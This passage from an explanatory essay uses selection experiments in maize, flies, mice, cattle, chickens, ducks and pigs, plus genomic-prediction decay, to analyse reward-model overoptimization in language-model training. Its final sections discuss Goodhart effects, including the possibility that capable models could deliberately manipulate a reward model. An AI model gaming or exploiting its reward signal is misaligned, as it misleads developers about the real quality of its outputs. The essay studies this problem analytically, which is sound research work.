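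Dudley concludes that the total progress was much greater than anyone could have predicted. One reason is that many genes affect oil. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports at least 50 gene regions behind the difference in oil, none of which accounts for more than 2% of it. Gene versions that raise oil were also fairly rare in Burr's White, with an estimated average frequency of 0.20, so they could become much more common. The starting population was therefore a poor guide even to the selected trait, which improved more than expected.

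The other traits followed no simple pattern. The following changes took place over the first 70 generations:

| Strain selected for | Unselected trait | Start | Generation 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | Protein | 10.9% | about 15% |
| Low oil | Protein | 10.9% | about 15% |
| High protein | Oil | 4.7% | no change |
| Low protein | Oil | 4.7% | 3.1% |

Protein rose by about the same amount in both oil strains. If a genetic correlation with oil had caused the changes, protein would have risen in one strain and fallen in the other. The cause could have been better soil, inbreeding or something else common to both strains, and Hopkins kept no unselected strain that could settle the question. Oil changed in only one of the two protein strains, so a single correlation can't explain that either.

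The result for starch was clearer. Starch fell by 9.9 percentage points in the high-oil strain between generations 65 and 100, while oil and protein together rose by 7.3. Most of this fall is arithmetic, because starch makes up much of the kernel and its share must shrink when others grow. But in the high-protein strain, starch fell by 9.3 points while protein rose by only 4.1. In crosses between the high- and low-protein strains, starch and protein had correlations of −0.82 to −0.96. These correlations agree with the trend, but they weren't forecasts, because geneticists made the crosses after about 70 generations of selection.

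Yield is harder to interpret, because the breeders never selected these strains for it. Inbreeding lowers maize yields, and every strain had an inbreeding coefficient above 0.8 by generation 70 (1 means completely inbred), so a poor yield wouldn't by itself prove a trade-off with oil or protein. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* reports that the yields of commercial maize varieties, which breeders did select for yield, improved by about 1% per year of release over the 70 years after 1930.

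### Flies, mice and chickens

Selecting in both directions from the same population helps separate a correlated response from a change that affects every line. Clayton, Robertson and colleagues did this in 1957 with the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. They selected for more or fewer bristles on the underside of the abdomen and also counted the bristles on the side of the thorax. With a constant genetic correlation, the thorax bristles should have changed by equal and opposite amounts. As Bohren and colleagues summarize the results, thorax bristles generally increased under upward selection but didn't change under downward selection.

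The results were also erratic, which Clayton and colleagues attributed to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies that occurs when only a few animals breed. Drift matters most when the genetic correlation is low, as it was here. Suppose the equivalent of 40 flies breed in each generation, the selected trait has a heritability of 0.5, the selection intensity is 1.4 and the genetic correlation is 0.1. The correlated response should be about 0.10 genetic standard deviations per generation, but the typical random change is 1/√40, or about 0.16, so even the direction of change is uncertain at first. After ten generations, the expected response is about 1.0 and the typical random change only about 0.5.

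Bohren and colleagues suggest instead that genes that increase both kinds of bristle were rare at the start. Upward selection would make these genes common and strengthen the correlation, while downward selection would remove them and weaken it. Both explanations could be true. When Reeve and Robertson selected fruit flies for wing or thorax length in 1953, the responses agreed well with the genetic correlation in the base population.

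Breeders can also work backwards from the responses to a realized genetic correlation. If R_X is the response of the selected trait and CR_Y the response of the other, the formulas for direct and correlated response give

$$r_G = \frac{CR_Y / \sigma_{A,Y}}{R_X / \sigma_{A,X}}$$

In theory, the realized correlation between two traits should be the same whichever trait is selected. Falconer tested this in *Selection of mice for growth on high and low planes of nutrition* (1960), treating growth on a rich diet and growth on a poor diet as two traits. He selected one line of mice for each trait and reared some mice from each generation on the other diet. Over the first four generations, the two realized correlations were 0.67 and 0.65, nearly equal as predicted. Over generations 5 to 13, they were 1.25 and −0.02.

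A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the starting variances and correlation no longer described these mice. The −0.02 means that nine further generations of selection on one diet brought essentially no improvement on the other. A breeder who checked the prediction after four generations would have had good reason to trust it. Other researchers found unequal realized correlations in flour beetles and chickens, although the difference was sometimes small. In Siegel's chickens, the realized correlation was 0.55 after four generations of selection for body weight and 0.45 after selection for breast angle.

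Bohren and colleagues argue that predictions of correlated response generally become inaccurate sooner than predictions of direct response. A trait's genetic variance is a sum of positive contributions, while the covariance of two traits can be a small difference between large positive and negative ones. Suppose genes that help both traits add 10 to the covariance and genes that help one but harm the other subtract 8, which leaves 2. If selection cuts the first contribution by a quarter, the covariance becomes −0.5. If each gene affects both traits equally strongly, the variance of the selected trait falls only from 18 to 15.5. For a reward model, proxy reward would keep rising at nearly its old rate after gold reward had started to fall.

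Genetic correlations can diverge between lines bred under the same program. In *Heritability and Genetic Correlation of Age at First Egg and Egg Number*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2025) studied four lines of chickens in Taiwan over 18 generations of selection. The breeders selected first on body shape and on weight at 16 weeks, then on the number of eggs laid by 40 weeks. Weight rose by 40% to 79%. By the end, the genetic correlation between egg number and the weight hens gained after starting to lay was positive in two lines and negative in the other two. But the study had only about 350 hens per line for each period analyzed, so some of the divergence is probably sampling error.

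### Dairy cows and broilers

Better breeding, feeding and management raised average milk yield per cow in the United States from about 2,400 kg a year in 1950 to about 8,300 kg in 2000. Over roughly the same period, the share of cows that conceived at the first insemination fell from about two-thirds to about 40%. Holsteins, the breed that supplies most American milk, are the standard example of this decline.

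The decline in fertility looks consistent with the theory. Geneticists usually estimate the genetic correlation between milk yield and fertility at around −0.3. With that value, each standard deviation of genetic progress in milk should lower fertility by 0.3 standard deviations, starting in the first generation. But most of the estimates come from herds that breeders had already selected heavily for milk, so they don't prove that anyone in 1950 could have forecast the decline.

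Fertility recovered after breeders began to select for it. In 2003, the main US selection index, which combines several traits in one score, started to include the pregnancy rate of a bull's daughters. Genetic merit for fertility soon stopped declining and began to rise slightly, while milk yield kept increasing. A negative correlation of this size still leaves many animals with both high yield and good fertility. Misztal and Lourenco, in *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, show the genetic and environmental trends separately, because management also affects pregnancy rates and can hide a genetic decline for years. Farmers installed fans and sprinklers, and they began to inseminate cows on a schedule when signs of heat became hard to detect.

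Heat tolerance also conflicts with milk yield. Misztal and Lourenco report a correlation of about −0.4, which implies that cows become steadily more sensitive to heat as breeders select for milk. A national evaluation of 9 million Holsteins estimated the genetic trend in the effect of heat on milk yield. Although breeders weren't selecting for heat tolerance itself, selection for fertility and survival offset part of its decline.

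Broilers, the chickens that farmers raise for meat, changed even more. Zuidhof and colleagues raised birds from a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain under the same conditions. At eight weeks, the older strain weighed about 0.9 kg and the newer one about 4.2 kg. Misztal and Lourenco list several side effects of selection for growth, along with the industry's remedies:

| Side effect | Remedy |
|---|---|
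| Unlimited appetite and obesity | artificial lighting schedules |
| Poor survival of males | extra males in the flock |
| More disease | antibiotics |
| Fewer eggs hatching | alternate heating and cooling in incubators |

All the broiler companies ran into similar problems at about the same time. Drift would have been unlikely to produce the same pattern in separate populations, so this is good evidence that selection for growth caused the problems, either directly or through the conditions in which fast-growing birds live. The list gives no starting correlations, though, so we can't tell from it whether the theory would have predicted them. Some of the problems are unsurprising, because birds that eat more grow faster, and increasing appetite may be the quickest way to breed heavier birds.

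In 1998, Rauw and colleagues reviewed the undesirable effects of selection for production in broilers, pigs and dairy cattle, citing more than 100 references on metabolism, reproduction and health. They warned that selecting animals by their DNA could speed up production gains and make the side effects worse. The review makes it hard to dismiss these effects as isolated accidents, but it doesn't show how often breeding programs have them, because the researchers were looking for cases where something went wrong.

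### Hens selected as groups

Selection sometimes fails even when breeders measure the trait they want. In 1982, William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, began an experiment with White Leghorn hens in shared cages, where hens often injure or kill each other by pecking. He housed each family of half-sisters together and kept or rejected the whole family based on its results, instead of choosing the best individual layers.

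Between the second and fourth generations, annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% to 8.8%, and the number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Muir kept the unselected control hens in single cages, so we can't tell from them how much of the change came from better conditions in the shared cages. A commercial strain, which breeders had selected mainly on individual performance, had much higher mortality in shared cages. That comparison is indirect too, because the commercial hens came from a different base population.

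The geneticist Bruce Griffing had explained in 1967 why the level of selection matters. Suppose each hen's genes have a direct effect d on her own egg count and an effect s on the count of every cage-mate. In a cage of n hens, hen i's count is dᵢ plus the s of each of the other hens. If the cage-mates are unrelated and breeders select individuals on their own counts, the average count responds in proportion to

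$$\mathrm{Var}(d) + (n - 1)\,\mathrm{Cov}(d, s)$$

If a cage holds nine hens, and each extra egg a hen lays because of genes for aggression reduces each cage-mate's laying by 0.2 eggs, the expression becomes Var(d) × (1 − 8 × 0.2), or −0.6 Var(d). Breeding from the best layers would then lower average egg production. Selecting whole cages by their total avoids this, because the total includes both the eggs a hen lays and the reduction she causes in the others' laying.

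In this example, egg count is both the proxy and the gold reward, but breeders apply it at the wrong level. Reinforcement learning has a partial counterpart, though this is again an inference. Even a perfectly accurate score for each answer leaves out any harm that an update does to other prompts through the shared weights.

### Ducks, rabbits and prawns

Among the longer experiments, the ducks selected for fertility agree best with the theory. Breeders in Taiwan chose them for the number of fertile eggs they laid after a single insemination. After ten rounds of selection, *Eleven generations of selection for the duration of fertility* compares the measured advantage over the control line with a predicted one:

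| Trait | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fertile eggs (selected) | 4.36 | 4.00 |
| Days of fertility | 4.45 | 4.53 |
| Hatched ducklings | 2.79 | 2.60 |
| Dead embryos | 1.57 | 1.08 |

But these predictions were calculated after the results were known. In animal breeding, a predicted breeding value is an estimate of an animal's genetic merit from all available records. Here, the records covered every generation up to the twelfth and included the ducks whose performance the researchers were comparing with the prediction. Close agreement therefore means that the statistical model describes the data well, but not that someone could have known the result in advance.

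The published figures allow a fairer test. Using data from the first five generations, the researchers estimated a genetic correlation of 0.92 between fertile eggs and days of fertility, and 0.91 between fertile eggs and hatched ducklings. By the twelfth generation, the selected line led the control by 4.07 genetic standard deviations in fertile eggs. Multiplying by 0.92 gives an expected lead of 3.7 genetic standard deviations in days of fertility, and the measured lead was 4.1. For ducklings, the same calculation uses tests on slightly older ducks because an incubator fault spoiled the earlier ones. The expected lead was 3.4, and the measured lead was 3.7.

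A correlation from early in the program therefore predicted the later results to within about 10%, once the direct response was known. The shift of 4.07 standard deviations is about 8 nats by the rough conversion, close to what OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs reached. The traits were unusually closely related, since a duck that stays fertile for longer will lay more fertile eggs. More embryos died in the selected line mainly because there were more of them, not because they were weaker. In the same later tests, 72.6% of fertile eggs hatched in the selected line and 73.1% in the control.

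Breeders in Valencia selected rabbits for ovulation rate, the number of eggs a female releases, hoping to increase litter size. After ten generations, females released more eggs and more embryos implanted, but more of the embryos died before birth. Peiró, Quirino and colleagues (2021), in *Correlated Response on Growth Traits and Their Variabilities to Selection*, report no correlated increase in litter size. Selection raised ovulation rate, the proxy, without changing litter size, which resembles a plateau in gold reward rather than a collapse.

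Peiró and colleagues mainly asked whether the crowded litters also grew more slowly. As controls, they raised descendants of frozen base-generation embryos alongside the tenth generation, so that differences in feed and weather would not affect the comparison. At 63 days, the selected rabbits were 70 grams heavier than the controls, which averaged 1.77 kg. A separate estimate of the gain from the pedigree was 112 grams. Both differences are small, and the probability that the true difference reached 10% of the control average was below 15%. The estimated genetic correlations between ovulation rate and growth, 0.11 to 0.28, are consistent with this, but they come from all ten generations.

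In the giant freshwater prawn, selection for growth raised harvest weight by about 7% per generation. Vu, Trong and Nguyen (2017), in *Effects of selection for fast growth on survival rate during grow-out phase*, analyzed 106,696 records from eight generations and estimated a genetic correlation between weight and survival of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.09. The estimated change in survival was never more than 0.13% of the average, though farmers had worried that faster growth would reduce survival and cancel some of the gain.

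The records show convincingly that selection for growth did not reduce survival, but less convincingly that it left survival unchanged. The selected line's published survival rate was higher than the control's in five of the six generations that had both, and 6.5 percentage points higher on average over all six. The statistical model adjusted for differences between the lines and for how those differences varied by generation, which could have removed some of a real genetic gain. Differences between ponds or batches could also explain the gap. Vu and colleagues note that studies of tilapia, carp and salmon also found that selection for growth had little effect on survival.

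### Predictions independent of the results

An estimate from the whole period can look accurate even when a forecast would have failed. Suppose a genetic correlation falls steadily from +0.5 to −0.5 during a program. An analysis of all the data might find a correlation near zero and correctly "predict" no net change in the other trait. A breeder at the start would have forecast a large gain. The following table therefore separates the experiments by the data behind each prediction:

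| Experiment | Source of the correlation | Expected change in the other trait | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medaka | unselected fish only | large line matures earlier | matured later |
| Mice | first four generations | growth improves on both diets | improvement stopped on one diet |
| Ducks | first five generations | +3.7 standard deviations | +4.1 |
| Rabbits | all generations | small gain in growth | small gain |
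| Prawns | all generations | little change in survival | little estimated change |

Only the first three experiments test a correlation against results that were used little or not at all to estimate it. One prediction had the wrong direction, one failed in one of two lines, and one held. Three experiments are too few to give a reliable failure rate. The agreement in the rabbits and prawns adds little confidence that a forecast would have worked, because those results helped to estimate the correlations.

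In the medaka experiment, the cleanest of the three tests, Le Rouzic and colleagues estimated a genetic correlation of 0.87 between size and early maturity, almost as high as in the ducks. They expected a heritability of 0.30 for size, but the realized value was 0.06 in the large line and −0.03 in the small one. The prediction failed while the large line was still less than one genetic standard deviation ahead of the control, or about 0.4 nats. Selection on two traits at once may explain the failure better than a short-lived correlation does.

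Predictions could fail even when the correlation was high or the shift was small. The ducks shifted by more than four genetic standard deviations and stayed close to the prediction, while the medaka departed from theirs within a shift of one standard deviation.

### Which results reach print

The published record probably makes side effects look more common than they are. Lameness in chickens or infertility in cows is a practical problem that someone will pay to study, while no one may ever write a paper about a trait that doesn't change. Misztal and Lourenco's list of more recent problems, such as worse sow survival and shorter teats in dairy cows, comes from informal industry reports, which exist only because someone complained.

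If 10% of programs had a serious reversal and researchers were five times as likely to write those up as the rest, reversals would make up 36% of published cases. In fewer than 36% of the experiments here did a wanted trait first improve and then fall below its starting level. Most of the failures were of other kinds: a correlation that was probably negative from the start in cows, a gain that never appeared in rabbits, and a response in the wrong direction in medaka. Selective publication therefore strengthens the case that reversals are unusual.

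Long records of direct response have the opposite bias. A breeder has little reason to continue a line that has stopped responding or can barely reproduce, so the programs that last for decades tend to be the ones that kept working. The Illinois experiment is famous partly because it never had to stop. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* describes large, continuing responses in other laboratory experiments of 100 generations or more. Lasting direct response is therefore still common, though those experiments have the same bias.

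Breeding also has a safeguard that reinforcement learning lacks. An animal too sick to survive or reproduce leaves no offspring, whatever its score on the selected trait, and farmers often remove animals with obvious defects before they breed. Training against a fixed reward model keeps reinforcing a harmful output as long as it scores highly. The rarity of reversals in livestock is therefore weak evidence that they will be rare in language models.

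## When a prediction is used on a changed population

In most of these breeding programs, breeders selected on a measured trait, such as oil content or body weight. Many breeders now select on a prediction instead. They fit a statistical model to animals with known performance, use it to score young animals by their DNA, and breed from those with the best scores. This method, called genomic selection, is the closest counterpart in breeding to optimizing against a reward model, because both select on a learned prediction. The predictions become less accurate as the population changes, and breeders have measured both the decline and the benefit of retraining.

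### How genomic selection works

Breeders start with a training population of animals that they have both measured and genotyped. Genotyping records which version of the DNA an animal carries at thousands of positions, or markers. Most markers have no effect of their own, but many lie close to a gene that does. The model estimates an effect β for each marker, then scores a new animal by adding up the effects of the versions it carries:

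$$\hat A = \sum_j x_j \hat\beta_j$$

Here x_j is a number representing the animal's genotype at marker j. Wolc, Arango and colleagues had 23,356 markers but only 777 genotyped chickens in their main training set (*Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations*, 2011). Ordinary regression has no unique solution when there are more effects to estimate than animals, so they used methods that pull the estimated effects toward zero.

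Genomic prediction is attractive mainly because a breeder can score a chick on the day it hatches instead of waiting for it to lay. *Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices using predictivity* (Misztal and Gowane, 2025) reports that breeders had genotyped more than 7 million US Holsteins by March 2024.

Accuracy is again used in the breeders' sense, which here means the correlation between predicted and true breeding values. Nobody can observe true breeding values, so breeders estimate accuracy by correlating the predictions with later measurements and dividing by the square root of the heritability. If the correlation with the measurements is 0.2 and the heritability is 0.25, the estimated accuracy is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

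### Why the predictions lose accuracy

Part of an animal's score reflects its family. If a hen's relatives in the training population laid well, the markers she shares with them raise her score, even if those markers aren't near a useful gene. Each generation halves the relationship to the training population, so the accuracy that comes from family relationships should be multiplied by √0.5, or about 0.71, each generation. *Predicting the accuracy of genomic predictions* estimates a factor of 0.70 from real breeding data. At that rate, 17% of this accuracy would remain after five generations.

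The rest of the accuracy comes from markers that lie near genes. Reproduction gradually separates a marker from its gene, just as it separates linked genes. If this happens with probability c in each generation, the association is multiplied by 1 − c each time. After ten generations, it keeps 90% of its strength if c is 0.01 but only 35% if c is 0.1. By the same paper's estimate, this part of the accuracy falls by only 3.2% per generation, which leaves 85% after five. Accuracy should therefore drop sharply at first and then decline slowly.

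William Muir, who ran the experiment with caged hens, found in a 2007 simulation that accuracy fell much faster when breeders selected on the predictions than when animals mated at random. The Bulmer effect is one reason. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.70, so its predictions account for 0.49 of the genetic variance and miss the other 0.51. If the breeder keeps the top 10% on predicted value, the variance of the predicted part is 83% lower among the parents. Their offspring get half of the original variance back through the reshuffling of genes, so the predicted part recovers to 0.49 × (1 − 0.83/2), or 0.29. The missed part stays at 0.51. The new accuracy is therefore √(0.29/0.80), or 0.60, even if every marker is still as close to its gene as before.

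Over more generations, gene versions with large estimated effects almost completely replace the alternatives, and most of the remaining differences come from genes whose effects the model estimated badly. A gene's effect can also depend on which other genes an animal carries. In simulations, *The long-term effects of genomic selection* found that such interactions made records from earlier generations less useful for prediction.

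A model that uses the genes themselves should lose less accuracy when associations break. *Incorporating information of causal variants in genomic prediction* tested this in simulated livestock. Adding the genes slowed the decline in accuracy only when they explained 80% of the genetic variance, and only in one of four types of model. For reward models, this suggests that scoring answers on the qualities that make them good helps the scores stay accurate as the policy changes. Lai and colleagues' comparison of two equally accurate judges also supports this, although it doesn't show that scoring on other qualities caused the collapse.

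### How large the decline is

In the 2001 simulation that introduced genomic selection, prediction accuracy fell only from 0.84 to 0.72 over five generations without new measurements. But the simulated population was not under selection, and only a few major genes affected the trait.

Hollifield, Lourenco and colleagues tested predictions on a commercial pig population in *Determining the stability of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values* (2021). They fitted models to performance records from the first four generations and used the models to score later generations. One trait was growth, with a heritability of 0.21 and about 161,000 records in the full data. The other was related to prolificacy (how many young a sow has), with a heritability of 0.06 and about 28,000 records.

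| Trait | Generation | Accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 5 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Growth | 9 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Prolificacy | 5 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Prolificacy | 9 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The slope shows how much of a predicted difference remained once all the records were available. By generation 9, two pigs predicted to differ by 1 unit in prolificacy differed by only 0.21 units on average. Both figures compare the old predictions with an evaluation based on more data, not with true breeding values. Similarly, reward-model experiments often use a stronger reward model as the gold reward.

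If a reward model deteriorated in the same way, it would still rank outputs better than chance, but a one-point rise in score would mean much less improvement than it did at the start. An accuracy test based only on rankings would not detect this change in scale.

The steep early drop occurs in chickens. In *Changes in Genetic Parameters and Accuracy of Genomic Selection*, Hidalgo Moreno (2021) found that accuracy in broilers fell by an average of 40% from the training population's offspring to its grandoffspring, but by only 4% in the generation after that. Wolc and colleagues found that average accuracy over 16 traits in laying hens fell from 0.43 in the first generation after training to 0.33 in the second.

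For some of the hens' traits, predictions stayed accurate much longer. After five generations, one of the models still had an average accuracy of 0.52 for the four traits that seemed to depend on the fewest genes, compared with 0.23 for the four that seemed to depend on the most. Predictions based on family records alone were practically useless for some traits after three generations. The hens were under selection throughout, so a learned prediction doesn't necessarily become worthless when people select on it.

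### What retraining restores

When Wolc and colleagues added one more generation to the training data, accuracy in the second generation rose from 0.33 to 0.49. This was higher than the original 0.43, partly because the number of genotyped birds had more than doubled. They recommend retraining every generation, and an earlier simulation they cite found that selection did little harm to accuracy as long as retraining was that frequent.

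Retraining can't bring back useful gene versions that the population has already lost. *Dynamics of long-term genomic selection* (Jannink, 2010) simulated 20 seasons of barley breeding, starting from the DNA of 192 real breeding lines. In each cycle, the breeder crossed the best 20 of 200 candidates. Genomic selection allowed one cycle per season, while selection on field measurements took two seasons per cycle. Genomic selection therefore gained more at first, but after about 12 cycles it had almost stopped improving the crop, and by the end selection on field measurements was improving it faster.

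The barley program reached a plateau mainly because its breeding population had lost many favorable gene versions and, with them, much of its genetic variation. The model had given some of these versions little weight because they were only weakly associated with any marker. A lack of fresh data doesn't explain the plateau, since the model had received new measurements every other season.

The second part of *The long-term effects of genomic selection* reports a related problem. Over 50 simulated generations, five times as many unfavorable gene versions spread to the whole population under genomic selection as under selection on measurements. Many spread because they happened to lie close to a favorable one.

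Jannink found a partial remedy: giving extra weight to marker versions that the model rated as favorable but were still rare. This hardly reduced early gains and raised long-term gains. It worked best when breeders did it from the beginning, before the rare versions disappeared. The equivalent for a language model would be to protect good but unusual kinds of answer early in training, because even a better reward model can't select answers that the policy has stopped producing.

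### Pigs under genomic selection

Selection can also change how traits relate to each other. Hidalgo, Tsuruta and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in genetic parameters for fitness and growth traits in pigs*, followed one commercial line from 2009 to 2018. They estimated heritabilities and genetic correlations for each of several overlapping periods of about three years, both with DNA data and from family records alone.

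| | With DNA, 2009–2011 | With DNA, 2015–2018 | Family records only, 2009–2011 | Family records only, 2015–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heritability of growth | 35.1% | 16.5% | 32.5% | 23.7% |
| Heritability of prolificacy | 8.6% | 5.6% | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Correlation of growth and prolificacy | −0.31 | −0.58 | −0.28 | −0.73 |
| Correlation of growth and a litter-survival trait | −0.27 | −0.45 | −0.30 | −0.65 |

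If a breeder had selected only on measured growth, at a selection intensity of 1, the formulas for direct and correlated response imply that growth would have improved by 0.59 genetic standard deviations per generation in the first period, while prolificacy would have fallen by 0.18. In the last period, growth would have improved by 0.41 and prolificacy would have fallen by 0.24. A breeder still using the first period's figures would therefore have overestimated the improvement in growth and underestimated the fall in prolificacy.

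In practice, prolificacy improved along with growth, because the company selected for both. Selecting for both may also have made the correlation more negative. Hidalgo and colleagues cite a theoretical result that selecting on several traits at once always moves their genetic correlations in an undesirable direction. The line had no unselected control, so we can't tell how much of the change genomic selection caused.

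The change isn't universal either. A broiler study published by the American Society of Animal Science (2024) found that heritabilities fell and marker effects changed, but it found no major changes in the genetic correlations.

Misztal and Gowane suspect that the pigs' correlations changed rapidly because an animal that uses more nutrients for growth has fewer left for reproduction. They also describe a correlation in dairy cattle that changed sign. Thin cows once tended to have longer productive lives, because a fat cow was storing energy instead of using it to make milk. As yields rose, cows began to need body fat to get through the months of heaviest production, and thin cows tended to have shorter productive lives. Thinness therefore predicted a longer or shorter productive life depending on how much milk cows were producing.

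Breeders need current estimates to correct for such changes. Misztal and Gowane propose a quick method that correlates the latest measurements of one trait with predictions for the other, then adjusts for heritability and accuracy. They tested it on a simulated correlation that fell by about 0.1 per generation. When they predicted the changing trait from the stable one, the estimates were within 0.05 of the true value. When they predicted the stable trait from the changing one, the estimates were off by up to 0.15, because the model of the changing trait was trained on two earlier generations and was about 1.5 generations out of date.

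Predicting a correlation before the new population exists is harder. *Multi-trait Improvement by Predicting Genetic Correlations in Breeding Crosses* (Neyhart, Lorenz and Smith, 2019) used marker effects to predict the genetic correlation between two traits among the offspring of a cross. In simulations, choosing crosses this way increased the combined gain in both traits by 11% to 27%. In 26 real barley populations, the predictions ranged in accuracy from about zero to 0.42, depending on the traits.

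### One trait in two environments

A prediction can also fail because someone uses it in a different place. The geneticist Douglas Falconer proposed in 1952 what plant breeders now do with yield on a research station and yield on a farm, which is to treat them as two correlated traits. With station yield as trait X and farm yield as trait Y, the formula for correlated response shows where to select. At equal intensity, the farm progress from selecting on the station, divided by the farm progress from selecting on the farm itself, is

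$$\frac{CR_Y}{R_Y} = r_G \frac{h_X}{h_Y}$$

Suppose yield has a heritability of 0.5 on the station, where conditions are uniform, and 0.2 on the farm. Selecting on the station then improves farm yield more than selecting on the farm does if the genetic correlation between station and farm yield is above 0.63.

A developer choosing a reward model faces the same choice, although this application is an inference. Trait X is a reward model's true accuracy on a public benchmark, and trait Y is its true accuracy on the outputs of the developer's own policy. The counterpart of h is the correlation between true and measured accuracy, which depends on the size of the test. If true accuracies average 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, that correlation is about 0.95 for a test with 2,000 comparisons and 0.68 for one with 200. A public benchmark with 2,000 comparisons is therefore a better guide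 to Y than a test with 200 comparisons on the policy's own outputs only if the correlation between X and Y is above 0.72.

### Reward models and their own family's outputs

Reward models can be biased toward some language models' outputs. Malik and colleagues collected outputs from eight language models for each of 977 prompts and compared how reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen ranked them. Each group of reward models ranked its own family's outputs slightly higher than the other groups did. Because all the groups ranked the same outputs, this difference indicates a bias rather than a difference in output quality.

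The difference was small but statistically significant, and it remained when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by training data. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data, which included outputs from the policy used in the PPO experiments, favored Tulu outputs more than models trained on the Skywork data did.

If this bias is a fixed bonus or penalty for Tulu outputs, it does not explain why Llama-based reward models did badly when used to train a Tulu policy. Every output in a batch comes from the same policy, and only differences between their scores affect training, so adding the same amount to every score would change nothing. The Llama-based models also had the best results of all in best-of-16, so the failure was not due to poor scoring of Tulu outputs from the start.

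Another possible explanation, by analogy with the decline of genomic predictions, is that the Llama-based models were accurate on the starting policy's outputs but lost accuracy faster than the others as training changed those outputs. For example, they could have rewarded features typical of Llama's writing that didn't make a Tulu answer better. Testing this would require measuring their accuracy on outputs from partly trained policies. The cause could also be something other than accuracy, such as scores that varied too little across the policy's outputs.

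Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself. With the same preference data and training settings, PPO scored 5 to 6 points higher with a reward model built on the model the policy started from than with two built on Llama.

### Updating the reward model along with the policy

Just as breeders retrain their models, developers can retrain a reward model on new preferences as the policy changes. They sample outputs from the current policy, have people or a language model compare them, retrain the reward model, and continue training the policy. Malik and colleagues cite work from 2022 and 2024 in which researchers retrained reward models as the policy improved.

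The invented example of proxy A shows why fresh comparisons help. Each harmful feature appeared in 1% of the starting policy's outputs, so only about 2% of random pairs had a given feature in one output but not the other. A reward model trained on 1,000 such pairs would have about 20 from which to learn that made-up citations are bad. At t = 3, when gold reward was already falling, made-up citations appeared in 17% of outputs, so about 280 of 1,000 new pairs would have them in only one output.

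The same calculation is a reason to keep the old data. By t = 3, each good feature appeared in 95% of outputs, so the share of pairs that differed in it fell from 50% to 9%. A reward model trained only on new comparisons would learn less about qualities the policy had already acquired. Hollifield and colleagues likewise found that old records added little for growth, where they had plenty of data, but more for prolificacy, where they had less.

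Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, updated a reward model and a policy together without collecting new preferences, on tasks where a program can check the final result. Their reward model is a language model that judges each step of an attempt as good (+1) or bad (−1), usually three times. With O as the final outcome, +1 for success and −1 for failure, and S₁ to S_m as the m verdicts on a step, the policy's reward for that step is

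$$R = O + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j$$

The reward model then receives R × S_j for each verdict. For example, if an attempt succeeded and the three verdicts on a step were +1, +1 and −1, R is 1.33. The reward model receives 1.33 for each positive verdict and −1.33 for the negative one. The average verdict can never outweigh the outcome, so R is never positive for a failed attempt or negative for a successful one. The reward model therefore learns mainly to predict success from attempts by the current policy.

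The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in a text-based game (AlfWorld), computer use (OSWorld) and coding (LiveBench). "New tasks" are of a different kind from those used in training.

| Tasks | Before training | Fixed reward model | Updated reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 39.0 | 51.1 | 55.6 |
| AlfWorld, new tasks | 44.9 | 59.3 | 61.8 |
| OSWorld | 40.4 | 48.3 | 49.6 |
| OSWorld, new tasks | 16.1 | 19.8 | 20.0 |
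| LiveBench | 31.3 | 38.8 | 40.0 |

Updating the reward model helped every time, but most of the improvement came from training against a fixed one. The differences are also small for tests of this size. On AlfWorld, 4.5 points is about six of the 140 tasks, and on OSWorld, 1.3 points is three of the 230. When Wang and colleagues also adjusted the difficulty of the training tasks to suit the policy, the scores rose further, to 60.2 on AlfWorld and 52.1 on OSWorld.

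The coding results show that a much better reward model can improve the policy only slightly. The reward model in these experiments wrote tests for the policy's programs. On LiveBench, updating the reward model raised the share of correct tests from 27.8% to 73.3%, but the share of problems the policy solved rose by only 1.2 percentage points. The policy probably had little to gain from better tests because its reward already included the true outcome.

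For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about overoptimization, where the policy's reward comes entirely from a flawed proxy. Most requests to a chatbot have no outcome that a program can check, so each update of the reward model would need new judgments from people or another model. These judgments can correct the old reward model's errors on the policy's new outputs, but not a bias that the judges share, such as a preference for long answers, because each new set of comparisons would contain the same bias.

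## When the proxy keeps rising and quality falls

A reward model stays fixed between retrainings while the policy keeps changing. Gold reward may eventually stall or fall while proxy reward still rises, which researchers call overoptimization. Experiments since 2022 have found it under both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. People now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that stops working once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

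| Effect | Why the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | a high score is partly luck | the top student in one exam usually does a little worse in the next |
| Extremal | the relationship is different at extreme values | longer answers are better up to a page, but not up to ten pages |
| Causal | changing the measure doesn't change the goal | careful answers cite sources, but adding citations doesn't make an answer careful |
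| Adversarial | someone with other goals exploits the measure | people breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

A regressional effect makes the gain smaller than the score suggests, but doesn't reverse it. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normal with the same variance. An output that scores 4 points above average on the proxy has an expected gold reward only 2 points above average, but for one that scores 6 above, the expected gold reward is 3 above, so further selection still helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that the real share of the proxy's gain equals the gold reward's variance divided by the proxy's variance.

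Extremal effects can turn a gain into a loss, because the extra length or confidence that once accompanied quality starts to reduce it. A causal effect may only waste effort, as with the citations, unless the added feature does harm itself. Gao and colleagues didn't expect adversarial effects in their experiments, because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, but they warned that their results might not extend to models that could.

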